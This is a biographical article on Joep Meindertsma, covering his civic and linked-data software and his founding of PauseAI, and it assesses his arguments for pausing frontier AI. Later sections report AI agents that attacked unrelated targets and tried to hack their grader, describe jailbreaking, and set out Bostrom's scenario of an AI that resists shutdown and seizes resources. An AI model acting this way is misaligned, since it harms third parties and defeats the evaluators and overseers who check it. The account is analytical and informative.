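# Joep Meindertsma: from civic software to the founding of PauseAI

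## Argu, Ontola and Atomic Data: his work in software

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, led it, and later became chair of its board. Before founding PauseAI, he spent most of a decade making software, first a website where citizens could take part in public decisions, then tools that let people keep control of their own data.

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, until developers can build such systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. It seeks this halt because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Its main worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at practically everything.

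### A website for public decisions

Argu, his earliest software project, was a platform for e-democracy, where citizens propose, discuss and vote on public decisions online. Meindertsma (2020) wrote in *Full-stack linked data* that it aimed to get more people politically engaged and ensure that decision makers heard their ideas. An organiser, such as a public authority, set a question (called an *uitdaging*, or challenge, in the Dutch interface), and participants answered with ideas, argued about them and voted. Organisers could also invite people by e-mail or link and set each group's permissions, according to the feature list in *Argu*, the code repository of Ontola, the company behind the platform. Customers could export all their data.

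The IT History Society, which keeps a directory of computing companies, says that Thom van Kalkeren, Meindertsma and Michiel van den Ingh founded Argu on 1 September 2014, with van den Ingh as chief executive. Meindertsma's own article puts the start in 2016. Both dates can be right if the company came first and the web application two years later. In an interview from about 2024, Meindertsma also said that he began working on online democracy some ten years earlier. He confirms van Kalkeren's involvement, naming him as chief technology officer and crediting him with most of the technical ideas, but the directory entry is the only source for van den Ingh's role.

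Argu's paying customers were governments, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2021), an international catalogue of software for civic life. The guide lists seven employees and three price levels: €3,000 a year, €12,000 a year, or a custom sum. If an employee cost €50,000 a year, Argu would have needed about thirty customers at the €12,000 rate to pay seven people, so custom contracts and other commissions probably brought in part of the revenue. *Linked Data Apps with React Made easy* (van Kalkeren, 2019), a set of slides for a developers' meeting in Amsterdam, lists other uses of the team's software. These included RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, a search service for municipal council records, and a platform for volunteers. At some point the company also began to host Argu for free, and it released the code under open licences.

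Argu was one of the developers that contributed to *Handreiking Digitale Democratie*, a late-2017 handbook on online participation for Dutch municipalities, written by de Zeeuw and Pieterse and funded by the Interior Ministry. The handbook quotes Argu's advice that municipalities tell residents at once what is possible and what is not. Argu also argued that officials should join the discussion and share what they know. Many authorities hold back for fear of steering the debate, but in Argu's view badly informed citizens do more harm to decisions. This fits the handbook's broader argument that consultation without influence on the outcome damages trust in government and people's willingness to take part again.

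Three years later, Ponsioen, de Veen and colleagues (2020) listed Argu in *Inspiratiegids Digitale Participatie* as one of several "dialogue tools" for public bodies that could not hold town-hall evenings because of the pandemic. They warned that such tools need a carefully planned process over a longer period, and that they had not thoroughly compared the tools on the market. The listing is therefore evidence that advisers to Dutch government knew of Argu, but little evidence of how good it was.

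It is not known whether Argu changed any public decision. For Stem van West, a comparable Amsterdam platform, de Zeeuw and Pieterse reported 19,867 visitors within a few months, of whom 5,589 voted, posted a plan or added an argument. The district's governing board had discussed six of the plans, and two were complete. No similar figures for Argu have come to light, nor has the name of any municipality that paid for it.

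### Why the team rebuilt Argu on linked data

Argu began as a conventional website written in Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications. The server assembled each page in full before sending it to the browser. Meindertsma thought this was a quick and effective way to start, but the drawbacks showed later. Because the pages drew directly on the server's internal database code, the team had never needed an API, a defined interface through which other programs can request data. Without one, customers could do little with their own data, and a native mobile app was hard or impossible to build. Pop-up menus, text editors and live notifications were awkward to add to pages assembled on the server. Most clicks also meant waiting for the server to respond.

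The team therefore split the application in two. The server would supply data through an API, and a separate program in the browser, written with the React library, would draw the screen. But the browser program needed its own definitions of a comment, a question and a vote, a map of which address led where, and every form with its rules for a valid answer. The server's code already contained all of this, so the team had to make each change to a feature twice.

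Van Kalkeren found a solution in the design principles of the web. A browser can show a website it has never loaded before because each page contains the links to the next. Van Kalkeren concluded that an application's data could work the same way, and that everything in Argu, down to the menu items, buttons and form fields, should have its own web address so that the browser program could navigate by following links.

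The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards, had long since published a model for this, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). RDF is the standard model for linked data, in which items and their properties have web addresses so that separate datasets can refer to one another. It states each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object. In one example from van Kalkeren's slides, the subject is question 5 on Argu, the predicate is "name" and the object is the question's title. Even the button for posting a new question was defined by a set of such statements, which gave its label, the kind of item it would create and the method for sending the result to the server.

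When a page loaded in the rebuilt Argu, the browser first received a nearly empty page and a small set of RDF statements. The browser program used these statements to determine what kind of thing to show, such as a question, and chose the component for displaying it. If the data for the question's comments were missing, the program fetched them from the comments' own addresses. After a vote or an edit, the server sent back only the statements to add, replace or remove. The browser program no longer needed its own copy of the server's map.

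In linked data, a link can point to any server, so an application can use whatever linked data other people have published. Meindertsma wrote that this had always been his "number one reason to believe in Linked Data". He also saw linked data as a way to weaken the hold of a few large companies on the web, since people could keep their data in their own storage and applications could still find it.

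Most of his article describes the difficulties. Hardly any existing software was useful, because practically all linked-data projects were viewers that displayed statements in a table, and Argu had to feel like a social media site. The data model, RDF, was also hard for programmers to work with. It identifies properties by long web addresses instead of the short names they were used to. It allows any number of values for the same property, so a program that looks up somebody's name may get three. It has no simple way to write an ordered list. A property can also hold different types of data, so a program has to check the type of every value it receives.

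A platform for collecting opinions needs many forms, and these posed a separate problem. The team tried SHACL, a language for checking whether RDF data have the right shape. SHACL could specify that a field was required, but not whether to show the options as buttons or a drop-down menu, or how to split a form across several pages, so the team extended it with its own terms.

The worst problem with linked data was slowness, which had also been one of the reasons for giving up the old design. Every item had its own address, so opening a single page could take more than a hundred separate requests. Van Kalkeren wrote an interface that accepted many addresses in one request, but the server still handled each item separately and repeated the same checks on the user every time. Converting data into RDF's text formats was also slow, until van Kalkeren devised a simpler format that made the server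 about twice as fast. When Meindertsma published the article, the team was writing a new database in the programming language Rust to store ready-made answers.

It is unclear how much of this counts against RDF in general. A very small company was trying to build a complete interactive product on a model designed for describing the world in formal statements. An archive that only wanted to publish its catalogue would run into few of the same problems. In Atomic Data's *Motivation*, a text from about 2021, Meindertsma attributed the slow spread of linked data partly to a lack of tools and partly to flaws in RDF.

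### Ontola and Solid

Meindertsma did this work through Ontola, where he has been chief executive. On its GitHub page, Ontola describes itself as a small software company in Utrecht that likes "making tools that give people more control over their data", and lists Argu and Solid as past work.

Solid is a project of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Its users keep their data in a personal store and decide which applications may read or change it, so they can switch to another calendar or photo album without moving the data. Ontola contributed DexPod, an application for such stores, and several software libraries. In NLnet's *Joep Meindertsma*, a podcast interview from about 2024, Meindertsma recalled having worked "quite closely" with Berners-Lee some years before. He kept Solid's goal but gave up on its approach because it relies on RDF, which he had come to think was too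 complex for ordinary developers to build with.

In the same interview he claimed that "nobody's actually using RDF in production". This is an exaggeration, and his own company is a counterexample, since Argu communicated only in RDF. But it conveys how he felt after working with RDF for several years.

### Atomic Data

In 2020 Meindertsma began to write down Atomic Data, a stricter form of linked data. According to the project, it started as an unnamed set of best practices for Ontola's work with RDF. The project's published chronology dates the first draft of the specification to June of that year and the first server program to August. Meindertsma had found that a specification of about seventy pages got nobody to act. He noted that Berners-Lee had supplied the early web with a working server and browser as well as a description, and he decided to do the same.

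A birth date shows the difference from RDF. Suppose that somebody wants to record when a woman named Anna was born. In RDF, with the web addresses shortened, the statement could look like this:

`ex:anna   ex:birthDate   "12 March 1990"`

Nothing in the basic model prevents a second statement that gives Anna's birth date as "spring 1991". A program that asks for the date then gets two answers, neither in a form it can easily calculate with. An RDF author can label a value as a date, but has to do so value by value. In Atomic Data the same fact looks like this:

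`{ "@id": "ex:anna", "ex:birthDate": "1990-03-12" }`

This is JSON, the text format most web developers use every day. Each property has one value, so Anna has one birth date. The property's address also leads to a definition, which requires the value to be a date in the order year, month, day. Software can look up that definition and reject "12 March 1990".

Atomic Data is a strict subset of RDF, so every Atomic statement can also be an RDF statement, and the server can export its contents in RDF formats. Existing RDF data isn't always valid Atomic Data, however. Someone whose dataset has multiple values for the same property or untyped dates has to clean it up first, which is a real drawback for a project meant to make everybody's data fit together.

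Atomic Data's statement of purpose begins with people's control over their data. In it, Meindertsma argued that large technology companies make services that work well together but badly with anyone else's, which makes them difficult to leave. Even volunteers' open-source programs often fail to work together, because making them do so is hard. He wanted everyone to have a private server for their own data, and suggested that an old smartphone with a broken screen, next to the router, would do. He also objected to how Facebook ordered its news feed, which he said served the time people spent looking at advertisements rather than their satisfaction. He told NLnet's interviewers about an alternative in which users would choose their own algorithm. His would help him understand the world without pulling him too far in one direction. He hoped that such open social media could make society a little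 less polarised. These plans kept Argu's concern with how people form opinions together, but not its focus on voting.

Public-interest grants made the work possible. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that finances free and open-source software, supported three of his projects through its NGI Zero programme: Solid Search, Atomic Data and Atomic Tables, a table editor. In an interview, Meindertsma argued persuasively that a company that must find customers first will build what they ask for, and the project will become less open as a result. In his view, grants could support the project until it had its first users, and an investor might then help turn it into a paid service. Even with the grants, the team was only two people: Meindertsma, who worked mostly on the server side, and his colleague Polle Pas, who worked mostly on the user interface.

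In January 2023, a few months before PauseAI began, Ontola was still looking for partners interested in more standardised and decentralised ways of storing data. Its notice *Graph Database + Headless CMS software development*, on the website of the European research programme Celtic-Next, listed Meindertsma as the contact. The company suggested online learning, web shops and website content management as uses, but not e-democracy.

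Argu was ending, and Ontola archived its code on 5 September 2023, so it can be read but not changed. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Argu* (2021) still listed the platform as active after a revision in April 2025, but probably nobody had checked the entry. The name survives in a small Ontola project, atomic-argu, for making project websites with Atomic Data's tools.

Atomic Data continued, and its main program, AtomicServer, has grown a great deal. In the interview Meindertsma had described it as a 12-megabyte file that combined a database with documents and tables. Atomic Data's *AtomicServer*, an undated page of the project's documentation, gives its size as about 70 megabytes and also lists group chat, video meetings, a drawing canvas, website publishing and connections to AI models. That is a long list for someone who had professed "a strong distaste for complexity", although the program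 is still a single file, free and under an open licence.

The more important change is the new "local-first" design, in which each device keeps its own copy of a person's data and works without a connection. The server stays reachable while the other devices are off, passes changes between them and keeps a backup. Every change is signed by its author, so whoever runs the server can copy the data but cannot forge an edit. This design is closer than earlier versions to the private server described in the 2021 text. People who do not want to run a server can have it hosted for them.

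It is not publicly known how many people use AtomicServer today, or how many developers outside Ontola have built on it. Meindertsma told NLnet that he used to call Atomic Data a standard, until somebody phoned him to point out that a standard is something other people have adopted. He hoped it would grow like the early web, slowly at first and then faster as each new application made the others more useful, and he said the hard part was convincing developers to use it. At about that time, the Atomic Data project still described version 1.0 of its programs as "quite a bit far away".

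## From reading about AI risk to founding PauseAI, 2014 to 2023

While building Argu and Atomic Data, Meindertsma also read about AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. His worry is usually traced to the book *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For years this interest did not affect his work. Then OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and ten weeks later he protested outside a Microsoft office in Brussels.

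### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts from the fact that people dominate the earth because of their intelligence. Gorillas are stronger, but their survival now depends on what people decide. If somebody built a machine much more intelligent than people, people could end up in the gorillas' position.

Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. In his view, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could therefore have no goal except making paperclips or calculating more digits of pi. Whatever its goal, having more computing power and raw materials and staying switched on would help it succeed. It would therefore have a reason to take what people need and to stop them from interfering, even if it bore them no ill will. Bostrom concluded that people have to learn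 how to control such a machine before they build one, since they may not get a second attempt.

Meindertsma reasons in much the same way. In a July 2025 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he said that people control the planet because they are smart, and that a superintelligence would very likely get whatever it wanted. If it wanted to calculate pi as effectively as possible, he said, it might take over all the world's computing power and convert as many atoms as it could into more.

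Pi is one of Bostrom's own examples, which suggests that Meindertsma knew the book. The evidence is weak, though, because such thought experiments had circulated for a decade by 2025. In that interview, he credited only one thinker with an idea: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who had compared humanity to ants. People don't plan to kill ants, but they build roads over anthills. Meindertsma did not mention Bostrom there or in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a long podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg.

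Meindertsma told Greenberg that he had thought about AI safety for about seven years before it affected him emotionally, which would mean he started around 2016. Bostrom's book had come out two years earlier, so he probably read it, but it is unclear how much of his concern came from Bostrom and how much from later writers.

Meindertsma accepted the warning in *Superintelligence*, but he did not work on methods for controlling a machine or giving it the right goals, which take up much of the book. He told Greenberg that he wanted a pause to "buy that group of people time", meaning the researchers who do work on those methods.

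### The change in his outlook

For most of those seven years he found the subject interesting but did nothing about it. He assumed the danger would come after his lifetime and was "somebody else's problem to fix". He later regretted not having spent the time on safety research.

He dated the change to "GPT-3, GPT-4". GPT-3 cannot have changed his plans much, because he drafted the first Atomic Data specification in June 2020, the same month OpenAI opened the model to outside developers, and he kept working on Atomic Data until 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. He said that around then he realised the danger could arrive within his lifetime, and perhaps quite soon.

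Part of the reason was that experts now expected advanced AI sooner. Meindertsma told Greenberg that AI researchers' average estimates of when machines would surpass people had dropped very quickly since GPT-3 and GPT-4. PauseAI's first press release cited a 2020 forecast that an AI would pass university entrance exams in 2050, which GPT-4 did in March 2023. For someone who had put the danger out of mind because it seemed so far off, a forecast that missed by 27 years was a good reason to reconsider. It was not a reason to believe that superintelligence was close, because an exam is a narrow test and the error in one forecast can't be used to work out how late the others are.

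He has also publicly given an emotional reason. He described the roughly two months around GPT-4's launch as a process of grief, like that of someone who has received a dangerous diagnosis. Before then he had accepted the argument intellectually, but it had not changed how he spent his days. He came to think that many other people were in the same position, and that they resisted the bad news partly because they saw nothing they could do about it. This view shaped the campaign he later started. Its protests and letters to politicians were meant both to influence governments and to give frightened people something to do, which he hoped would make the danger easier for them to believe in.

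He has also acknowledged a less noble possible motive. AI tools were getting better at programming, and he expected them to build a far better database than his within a few years, which may have made it easier to put his aside.

### A letter for six months, a campaign for longer

Later in March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules with outside experts. The letter said that governments should force them to stop if they did not do so quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

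On 31 March TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, responded to the letter with a comment, *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023). It complained that five large technology companies had invested $223 billion in AI without making it do what people want. Like the letter, it called for urgent action.

Meindertsma wanted a similar pause, but a longer one. Both proposals would let people keep using existing models and let developers keep building smaller ones. But a six-month pause can end before anyone has learned how to make the next model safe. Meindertsma explained on Clearer Thinking that PauseAI's pause would last until developers could build the largest systems in a provably safe way. He also wanted agreement beforehand on who would own and control such a system. Whoever wanted to resume would bear the burden of proof, and the pause would have no end date, which is one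 of the main complaints against it.

The letter appealed first to the laboratories, with governments as a fallback, whereas PauseAI appealed directly to governments because it did not expect the companies to stop on their own.

These differences were less sharp at first. In May 2023 PauseAI asked for a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared" and did not mention provable safety. It also invited Microsoft to support "a pause on giant AI experiments", which is nearly the title of the letter.

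Meindertsma launched the campaign in Utrecht that month. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk. He did not resign, and a year later Clearer Thinking still introduced him as chief executive of Ontola, adding that he had decided to spend most of his time on preventing an AI catastrophe.

Will Petillo, who joined early on, recalled in Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* (2025) that PauseAI was at first just a Discord server, an online chat group, where Meindertsma did some of the work and most of the others offered moral support. Petillo said he did not know the exact history, but understood that Meindertsma had seen no sustained effort to bring about a pause and so had started one himself. That seems plausible, because the letter had collected thousands of names but did not commit anyone who signed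 it to further work.

### Brussels, 23 May 2023

A handful of volunteers gathered at midday on a Tuesday outside the Microsoft Innovation Center in the Rue Montoyer in Brussels. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, particularly the European Union, to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which was then building the most powerful models. PauseAI argued that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were in a race that rewarded them for making their systems more capable and for spending as little as possible on safety.

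The press release, in Dutch and English, explained why the protesters wanted a summit and not simply a promise from Microsoft. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so none will volunteer, and governments have to impose the pause. But a country that stops alone has the same problem, so governments have to agree on it together. (In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, made an urgent call for a pause and other American technology leaders supported it, as NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* reported. But asking for a general pause is different from stopping alone.)

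Other parts of the press release were less careful. It credited GPT-4 with a "verbal IQ of 155", although Meindertsma later told Greenberg that placing AI on an IQ scale was a common trap, since a model can hold far more knowledge than any person and still be worse at reasoning. It also said that most of the open letter's more than 27,000 signatories were AI researchers or well-known technology figures. This is doubtful, because anyone could sign the letter and its organisers did not check names at first.

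Meindertsma recalled on Clearer Thinking that seven people took part. "We were not professional protesters", he said. He had told a journalist beforehand that the event would probably be the world's first protest against AI as an existential threat. The journalist came and talked with the group about AI safety for half an hour. Politico then published an article, which Meindertsma considered fair.

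He also recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was going to speak at the venue. The announcement does not mention this. It quotes Altman on the dangers of AI, but under the heading "Why at Microsoft?" it gives only the investment and the race as reasons. The group may have had more than one reason for choosing the building, but it is odd that PauseAI left out a talk by Altman, which would have helped attract participants to a protest that needed them. The investment is the safer explanation because the announcement dates from the time and his recollection from months later.

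In PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an unnamed member wrote that the protests at Microsoft and OpenAI were also partly meant to get AI companies to admit there was a danger, because the companies had been almost silent about the risks until May 2023.

PauseAI calls Brussels its first public action, but its early list of protests includes two earlier ones: one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. PauseAI labelled two other protests on the list "not officially PauseAI", but not these. In the plan for London, PauseAI (2023) left the press release to an organiser named Alistair and referred readers to its collection of quotations from experts. Most likely Brussels was the first protest that Meindertsma led, while people in other cities were already using PauseAI's name and material. If so, the campaign was international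 within its first month, although it was tiny everywhere.

### "The next couple of months"

By mid-June PauseAI had nearly 300 members. In *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, a Euronews article, Khatsenkova asked Meindertsma what frightened him most. Meindertsma, a software developer, named zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. An AI good at finding such flaws could break into systems everywhere, and the damage could be enormous if companies and governments had by then connected AI to power grids or weapons.

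He still wanted one government to convene a summit and secure a moratorium. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, but it produced no moratorium, and there is no evidence that a campaign of 300 people had brought the summit about.

In the same interview he explained why he had stopped working on his "database thing". He felt there was "a real chance that in the next couple of months" somebody would invent a superintelligent machine, and that this would end humanity as we know it.

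Nobody invented such a machine that summer, and two years later Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter that AI models were "just not smart enough" yet to run the world from a data centre.

Meindertsma told Euronews that the forecast was "enough reason" to give the campaign everything he had. He thought superintelligence might arrive by August, which explains his hurry and probably why he took leave instead of campaigning in the evenings.

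His case for a pause depended on it much less. He argued on Clearer Thinking that nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, so it would be reckless to wait until dangerous AI was likely. He thought the chance that the next training run would create a dangerous system had already passed 1%, which was enough for him to want to stop, but he did not say how he had arrived at that number. If ten training runs in a row each carried a 1% chance, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them created a dangerous system. A quiet summer therefore neither refutes nor supports his estimate.

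One possible source is the Brussels press release. It quoted Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying he had never met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk from training a next-generation model at "less than 1% of blowing up the planet". But Tallinn was talking about the chance of a catastrophe, whereas Meindertsma was estimating the chance that somebody would create a system capable of causing one.

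"A real chance" also sounds like much more than 1%. If he meant close to even odds, he was badly wrong about how near superintelligence was in June 2023. Mistakes like this damage a campaign about extinction. As PauseAI acknowledges in its essay on psychology, people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a newcomer has good reason to suspect that PauseAI is another doomsday cult. When Greenberg asked him about timing, Meindertsma talked about the risk of the next training run and did not name a date.

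## His public case for a pause, and the objections to it

Meindertsma wants governments to step in before training starts because he worries about what the next training run might produce. He described this policy in most detail in a 2023 article with Otto Barten, the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such dangers. They proposed that governments prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators would judge a model's likely capability by the amount of computation its training needed, adjusting for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

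Meindertsma at first argued that the United States and Britain, where the leading laboratories were, could start a pause at short notice. A treaty and an international agency would follow, preferably with China taking part, and controls on hardware would come later. By July 2025 he had dropped the national first step, and he told Corporate Crime Reporter that only a global pause would work.

### Why he would stop training and not only release

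His main argument is that a pause, unlike superintelligence, can be undone. "We can press play again", he said on Clearer Thinking. Greenberg had suggested that developers would find the proposal frustratingly vague, since nobody could tell them when the pause would end. Meindertsma agreed that it was vague but thought continuing development was worse, because it amounted to an irreversible decision.

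The claim that superintelligence is irreversible depends on people being unable to take back control. Barten and Meindertsma compared a contest with superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which everybody can predict the winner even though nobody can predict the moves. A reader objected that he could easily beat a chess computer if he took away its queen, and that there are no earlier games between people and superintelligence to learn from. The objection is fair, because people would start with control of the power stations and data centres, and the analogy doesn't show that this advantage would be too small for them to win.

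A pause would also cause permanent losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has an obvious interest in continuing, but he also has a personal reason. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Another objection is that a pause might never end. Katja Grace thinks this risk is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could do so much for them (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). That seems right, but it doesn't help those who die in the meantime. Reversibility is a good reason to pause only if the chance of catastrophe is large enough to outweigh such losses.

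Meindertsma thinks it clearly is. He asked Corporate Crime Reporter whether anyone would board a new plane for a test flight if its engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%. The figure is AI researchers' average estimate of the chance that superintelligence would lead to very bad outcomes, such as human extinction. A few very high answers can raise an average, but most people would also refuse to board at 5%.

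To illustrate how unpredictable new models are, he asked Greenberg to picture a round chart with a spike for each ability. Some combinations of spikes would be dangerous, he said, whether or not the model counted as superintelligent, and developers can't tell beforehand which combination they will get. The expense of training also gives them a reason to make each model much larger than the last. He therefore wanted governments to treat every model above a certain threshold as dangerous.

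By the time of the interview in April 2024, President Biden had ordered companies to test models before release. Meindertsma welcomed this but told Clearer Thinking that such tests come too late, because a company could still create a dangerous model. Somebody could then steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's Llama, or it could do harm inside the laboratory. Testers can also miss abilities, and a model can gain new ones after testing when people connect it to other software or give it long-term memory.

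An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives some support to his point about the laboratory. A swarm of the company's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating them. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. No customer had misused the agents, so a test for misuse by customers would not have prevented the incident.

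### The "provably safe" condition

Meindertsma's condition for ending the pause was that AI be "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee that a system would not do very unsafe things, such as pursuing its own objective while resisting shutdown, or helping someone make a biological weapon. He wanted developers to have this guarantee before they released the system, or even before they trained it.

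Greenberg immediately objected that a model that can find security flaws in its user's code can find them in anyone's code, and that it cannot determine whose code it has been given. Meindertsma conceded the point. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and he added, "I don't even know exactly how to define it".

This is a serious gap, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove. The same description of a flaw helps one reader repair a program and another break into it, and a theorem about the model cannot show which of them will read it.

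He was more certain that existing systems are "provably not safe". Users had jailbroken practically every language model, using cleverly worded requests to make it break its developer's rules. The logic is sound, since one counterexample refutes a guarantee. But some of those rules forbid things like racist remarks, which are far less serious than extinction, and tricking a model into breaking a rule doesn't show that it has dangerous aims of its own.

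Greenberg then pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, because somebody could use it to beat a person to death. If any possible harm justified a ban, governments would have to ban flashlights, so the standard has to depend on how severe the danger is. Meindertsma replied that he didn't know how strict the standard should be. Perhaps it would be enough if the system could not escape human control, or perhaps it should be much safer than that. He would let mathematicians and experts on AI safety write the standard.

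The weaker version is easier to defend because it deals with the flashlight and doesn't require a model to guess its users' intentions. But Barten and Meindertsma had asked for much more. Regulators would have to be convinced that a model would not take over or set off an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI. Researchers would have to "decisively" solve alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values. Society would also have to address how to combine the values of people who disagree. Read strictly, that last condition could keep the pause in place forever, which would make it much less reversible than Meindertsma says.

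### Cheap zero-days

Meindertsma's most detailed example of a dangerous AI ability comes from his own field, software. He estimated in 2024 that a zero-day vulnerability cost about $100,000. If AI cut that price to a few cents, many more people could find flaws in widely used software, and most of them would want to fix those flaws. But he estimated that defenders need a couple of weeks on average to patch existing systems, while attackers can strike immediately. During those weeks, a small number of people could do enormous damage.

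Some of this has happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. It adds that the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them, which is the delay that worried Meindertsma.

But Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, whereas in Meindertsma's example everyone gets the ability at the same time. So the results support his view that patching is too slow, but they don't show what attackers would do with such a model. The defenders' head start also depended on one company's choice, and he would say the next company may choose differently.

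### Would others simply carry on?

Greenberg also raised the common objection that under any pause, responsible developers would stop while the worst ones continued. Meindertsma agreed that this would happen if governments only threatened companies with fines. He thought governments would have to make it hard to train a large model at all, and that they could do so through compute governance, which means tracking and restricting the chips needed for training.

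The supply chain makes this plausible. Nvidia supplied nearly all the chips for training AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and TSMC depended on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter that he would keep these companies running and supervise their customers. He said a country can get equipment for enriching uranium but has to accept surveillance and safety checks. Similarly, a buyer could have AI chips as long as it did not build models that were too large or powerful.

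He added that the world can prevent countries from making nuclear bombs, so it can probably prevent superintelligence too. This is too optimistic, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. AI may also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that inspection regimes for other weapons took decades to build.

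American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a test of his idea, and they have gaps. The US Justice Department has prosecuted people for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Chinese laboratories could also use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. The supervisors Meindertsma proposes would therefore have to track who uses the chips as well as who buys them.

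Even leaky chip controls seem to slow developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was not money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. These controls target China, but China would be a party to the treaty Meindertsma wants and could help enforce the controls.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a given model takes 1/36 of the original computation after two years and 1/216 after three. Barten and Meindertsma's limit would have to fall just as fast, and regulators would have to watch more and more data centres.

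Restricting chips should slow the discovery of better algorithms too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic described progress in large-scale research as depending mostly on tools and resources, which limit how many experiments a laboratory can run. Compute governance could probably delay dangerous models by years, but Meindertsma's pause has no end date, and compute governance is much less likely to hold off such models indefinitely.

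### Would the extra time help?

Some people who take the danger seriously think a pause would hurt the research it is supposed to help. Safety researchers learn by trying a method on a real model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 and weaker models, which already did more or less what people asked. These critics also worry that a sudden leap could follow a pause, the kind of progress that gives researchers the least time to correct mistakes. If chips' performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, developers could buy sixteen times as much computation for the same money after a ten-year pause.

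Meindertsma replies that safety researchers need more time, whatever methods they use. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about what they can learn from weak models. Greenberg raised a similar point with him on Clearer Thinking, suggesting that developers might have to reach safety by building a version, fixing its faults and building the next. Meindertsma answered that commercial pressure was setting the pace. He said OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and Google had then rushed out its Bard model without mentioning safety. That is a good criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that researchers could do without new models.

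Amodei agrees with the critics about 2023. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, Meindertsma's argument for buying time is much stronger now than when he first made it.

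The effective accelerationists, who argue with PauseAI mostly on Twitter, reject a pause for other reasons. According to Meindertsma, their main reason is that they believe AI poses no catastrophic risk. He called this "hopelessly naive", given the danger of cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI, and said that most AI scientists think at least some of these risks are worth worrying about.

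Accelerationists also argue that everybody should have their own superintelligence, so that nobody has too much power. Meindertsma thought such a world would be extremely unstable. One owner might use a system to seize land or disable the others, and he expected only one superintelligence to remain. In his view, accelerationists who want to spread power should therefore support a pause until people know how to share it.

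They have some reason to distrust this offer. Meindertsma told Greenberg that it would probably be "way safer" if a single organisation had the sole right to develop frontier AI, as the campaign group ControlAI had proposed. He admitted that this would concentrate enormous power, but he preferred an organisation under democratic control to OpenAI or DeepMind. An accelerationist could answer that the organisation might not stay under democratic control for long.

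### The companies' statements in 2026

In 2025 Meindertsma said PauseAI's main goal was to keep AI from becoming good enough to contribute meaningfully to AI research, because models far smarter than people would follow. AI has since passed that point. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the baseline and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

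In the same June publication, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. It expected to join a pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. Meindertsma had been making much the same argument since 2023, but he concluded that governments should impose a pause, whereas Anthropic promised research into how one could work.

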